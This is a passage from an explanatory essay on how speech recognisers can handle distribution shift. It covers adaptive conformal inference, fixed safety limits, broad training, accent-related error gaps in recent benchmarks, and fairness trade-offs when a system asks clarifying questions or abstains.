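If the new order comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. This holds however bad the recogniser is, because a bad recogniser produces larger sets. The system can act when the set contains only "fifteen", and can ask the customer to choose when it contains both "fifteen" and "fifty", so the set also helps the system find the right question.

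The guarantee fails under distribution shift. Suppose that, with the chosen threshold, the sets contain the right answer for 95% of quiet orders and 50% of noisy ones. If one in ten of the original orders was noisy, the overall rate is 90.5%. In a café where half the orders are noisy, it falls to 72.5%.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a correction for covariate shift by Tibshirani and colleagues that applies importance weighting to the original orders. In the example, each noisy order counts five times and each quiet one about 0.56 times, which raises the threshold until the weighted share of misses is 10%. The correction works only if the shift is covariate and the engineer knows the weights or can estimate them very accurately.

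The method also gives the new order a weight and treats its score as infinitely large. If the weights of the original orders add up to 100, a new order with a weight above about 11 makes up more than 10% of the total. No finite threshold is then high enough, so the set contains every possible answer. The sets therefore widen as an order becomes more typical of the café and less typical of the original recordings. This is a graded response to the size of the shift, but like all importance weighting, it becomes unreliable when the shift is large.

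A method by Cauchois and colleagues, which Gibbs and Candès also describe, requires only an upper limit on the size of the shift, measured by a distance called an f-divergence. It uses one cautious threshold that works for every shift up to that limit, but the engineer has to choose the limit without data that would reveal the shift's true size. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) lists further versions, including one for label shift and one that gives more weight to data from distributions closer to the current one.

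### Adjusting without measuring distance

Gibbs and Candès' own method, adaptive conformal inference, doesn't measure the shift at all. After each prediction, it checks whether the set contained the right answer and adjusts the miss rate α(t) that it uses to calculate the next threshold:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the miss rate the engineer wants, and err(t) is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. The step size, γ, was 0.005 in the paper's experiments. Suppose both α and α(t) are 10%.

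- After a miss, α(t+1) = 0.1 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0955. The threshold rises, so the next set is likely to be larger.
- After a hit, α(t+1) = 0.1 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.1005. The threshold falls slightly, so the next set may be smaller.

One miss cancels out nine hits, so α(t) holds steady only when one set in ten misses. If a sudden shift makes every set miss, α(t) falls below zero after 23 misses, and the set then contains every possible answer.

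Over T predictions, the actual miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

With the values above, this is 181 / T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 orders and 1.8 after 10,000. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift such as the law firm wanting every "um" in its transcripts. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a target of 90%. A fixed setting strayed far from the target for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method performed well on all 12.

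The amount of shift still matters for choosing γ. A larger γ follows changes faster but makes the sets swing between too large and too small. In theory, the best γ is proportional to the square root of how much the ideal α(t) changes from one prediction to the next, so if it changes four times as much, γ should be twice as large. In practice, nobody knows the ideal α(t), so the engineer has to guess the best γ.

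The method also needs to learn the right answer after each prediction. The stock market provides one every day, but a customer who gets the wrong coffee may drink it without complaining. If the system counts that prediction as correct, its sets will become too small. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all orders. If one customer in nine is Glaswegian, the sets could contain the right order 50% of the time for Glaswegians and 95% for everyone else, and the average would still be 90%.

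### Graded responses and hard limits

Lohn argues for graded responses because some systems have to act even when an input is unfamiliar, and a single alarm gives them too little information. In the earlier table, an alarm set at 5% would go off at both a 6% and a 20% chance of error, although the best response is a closer microphone at 6% and a question at 20%. The weakness of graded responses is that they depend on p, which the usual estimators tend to put too low when the shift is large.

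Safety engineering traditionally relies on fixed limits, with a preset response when a limit is crossed. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter with a rule that overrides the learned controller and spins the propellers to gain height whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. The rule doesn't use the controller's confidence, so it still works when the controller is confidently wrong, and engineers can test it before the first flight. They also mention reachability analysis, which keeps a system in situations from which a known, cautious controller can always bring it to safety.

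At the clinic, the rule could be that no voice command can switch off the vaccine fridge, even one from a familiar voice in a quiet room. Chow's rule also supports this when the stakes are high enough. If a mistake costs a million and a question costs 5, the chance of error has to be below 0.0005% for the system to act without asking. Showing that it is that low would take about 600,000 test commands without a mistake, which is far more work than setting a fixed rule.

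Amodei and colleagues think hard-coded rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. They doubt designers could list every possible failure of an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. A limit also needs a safe fallback, which Lohn's car without a steering wheel doesn't have. If the café's limit is a noise level, the recogniser might switch off every Saturday morning, when the café needs it most.

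### Broad training instead of detection

The third position is that developers should make shifts rare by training on nearly everything. Whisper is the best-known example in speech. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of recordings. That is more than 50 times the hours of English speech used to train *Deep Speech 2*, although Whisper's recordings cover many languages. On this view, a detector is an extra component that can fail, and café noise or a Glaswegian accent is not a shift for a model trained on thousands of examples of each.

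Metzger and colleagues tested whether this has closed the gap between accents. They ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets that the developers hadn't used for their own tests. In each dataset, they compared a standard accent (mainstream American or southern British) with the accent with the highest average WER. Averaged over the recognisers, the gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from a novel.

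The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. In one of these, the recogniser that did best on Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the gap widened again with each of the latest releases. Progress could also reverse suddenly. MMS, which Meta built to cover over a thousand languages, had a WER 65 points higher than the previous recogniser in the series on one set of sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. These figures overstate the gap that a typical speaker faces today, because they are based on the worst accent in each dataset and the averages include old recognisers.

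Supporters of broad training could reply that developers haven't tried it properly for accents, since training on more hours and more languages doesn't necessarily add more accents of English. Metzger and colleagues point out a similar gap in testing, where only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' technical reports took accent diversity into account. A new model could therefore get much worse for some speakers without its developers noticing.

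Newer tests give a better idea of how the leading recognisers perform. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on spontaneous speech from YouTube, with ten hours for each of six accents.

| WER, % | Chinese | Indian | Japanese | Filipino | Scottish | Singaporean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large v3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| Google Chirp 3 | 16.8 | 8.1 | 18.7 | 12.0 | 31.3 | 16.6 |
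| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 18.7 | 11.8 | 25.6 | 20.1 | 36.4 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 13.0 | 7.2 | 15.7 | 11.7 | 24.3 | 12.5 |
| Lowest of all 15 systems | 13.0 | 7.0 | 15.3 | 10.8 | 23.7 | 12.4 |

Scottish English had the highest WER for 12 of the 15 systems, and even the best system got nearly a quarter of the words wrong. So the Glaswegian customer may still be poorly served. But the videos also differ in topic and recording quality, and the benchmark has no mainstream American or British speech for comparison, so the table doesn't show how many of the errors come from the accents.

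*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) directly compares WER for native and non-native speakers. Among the systems it highlights, the gap ranged from 2.15 points for ElevenLabs Scribe to 8.04 for AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro. The accent test was small, with ten clips for each of 23 accents and about an hour of audio in total. Gemini labelled the accents, and people checked the labels. The researchers work for Hume AI, a voice AI company, so an independent replication would be useful. Scribe had the lowest error rate on accents in this test but did worse than Whisper on all six accents in *GigaSpeechBench*, so a café chain should test recognisers on its own customers' speech.

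*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), an evaluation of dictation software, found that every system had about the same word error rate on the 25 messages, out of 90, that had a mostly South Asian accent as on the rest. But a fan was running during 16 of the 25, and the reader was deliberately mixing accents, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary South Asian speakers. The accent classifier also labelled 98% of whispered speech as American. A system that adapted in proportion to measured accent distance might therefore treat anyone who whispers as having an American accent.

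The best recognisers now seem to have a gap of a few points between native and non-native speakers as groups, and of ten points or more for some individual accents. Broad training lowers p for most customers, but doesn't reveal what p is for the next order. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had already seen broad training work for speech, but they still wanted systems to detect situations the training data didn't cover.

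### Who has to answer the questions

A system that asks a question whenever the chance of error is high will ask some groups more often than others. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested five speech recognition systems on 19.8 hours of interviews with 42 white and 73 Black Americans. The average word error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. The gap was just as large when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it to how the systems handled sound rather than to grammar or vocabulary.

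The averages don't show how bad the worst cases are. According to *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, Stanford Engineering's news article about the study, the systems got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the samples from Black speakers, compared with under 2% of those from white speakers. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) cites a similar pattern in an audit of speakers from 171 birth countries, where sub-Saharan Africans had the highest error rates.

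Suppose a café's recogniser has a 20% chance of error on difficult orders and a 1% chance on easy ones. Difficult orders make up 10% of those from Americans and 40% of those from Glaswegians. A mistake carries a loss of 100. Asking the customer a question carries a loss of 5 and always reveals the correct order.

| Per 1,000 orders from each group | Americans: questions | Americans: mistakes | Americans: cost | Glaswegians: questions | Glaswegians: mistakes | Glaswegians: cost |
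|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 29 | 2,900 | 0 | 86 | 8,600 |
| Ask when the chance of error is above 5% | 100 | 9 | 1,400 | 400 | 6 | 2,600 |
| Ask each group 100 times | 100 | 9 | 1,400 | 100 | 66 | 7,100 |

If the system never asks questions, Glaswegians get three times as many wrong orders as Americans, even though the two groups appear to be treated equally. Under Chow's rule, Glaswegians get fewer wrong orders than Americans but are asked four times as many questions. Limiting the questions so that both groups get the same number brings back most of the wrong orders. Chow's rule is best for both groups in this example, but Glaswegians still get worse service because the recogniser is less accurate on their speech.

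This assumes that the recogniser is less confident on difficult orders. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied what happens when confidence is a worse guide to whether an answer is correct for some groups than for others. It used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer. For example, X-rays of patients with fluid around the lungs often show the chest tube used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients.

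When the classifiers withheld their least confident answers, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The accuracy of the worst-performing group fell on one dataset, rose and fell on three, and rose slowly on the last. There, withholding half of the answers raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20.

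Abstaining can lower accuracy. An answer's margin is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong, so withholding unsure answers removes the margins near zero. If a group's margins are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, its accuracy is 84%, and withholding every answer with a confidence below 1 raises this to 96%. If another group's margins have a mean of −0.25 and the same standard deviation, its accuracy is 40%. The same rule lowers this to 32%, because more of the group's very confident answers are wrong than right.

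Jones and colleagues partly solved this problem by training the classifier to be about equally accurate for every group before it abstains. Abstaining then helped every group. This method requires a group label for each training example, and the tests didn't include speech, so they don't show how strong the effect is for accents. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) instead adjusts a finished classifier to meet chosen limits on unfairness and on how often it abstains. The adjustment needs only unlabelled data, but the result's accuracy still depends on the original classifier.

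The cost of a question may also differ between customers. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that recognition failures made African American users feel othered. Being asked to repeat yourself in four orders out of ten is probably more than four times as annoying as being asked in one. But if the café enters a higher cost into Chow's rule, the system asks less and makes more mistakes. In the example, once a question costs more than 20, the system stops asking about difficult orders and again makes 86 mistakes with Glaswegians. Asking a more specific question, such as "fifteen or fifty?", would lower the cost instead.

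Each answered question also gives the café a recording with a known right answer. After 1,000 orders, the café would have 400 difficult examples of Glaswegian speech, which it could use to adapt or retrain the recogniser. This follows the 2016 suggestion of practising on accented speech, with customers supplying the recordings. The café could also pay some Glaswegians to record orders before it installs the system.
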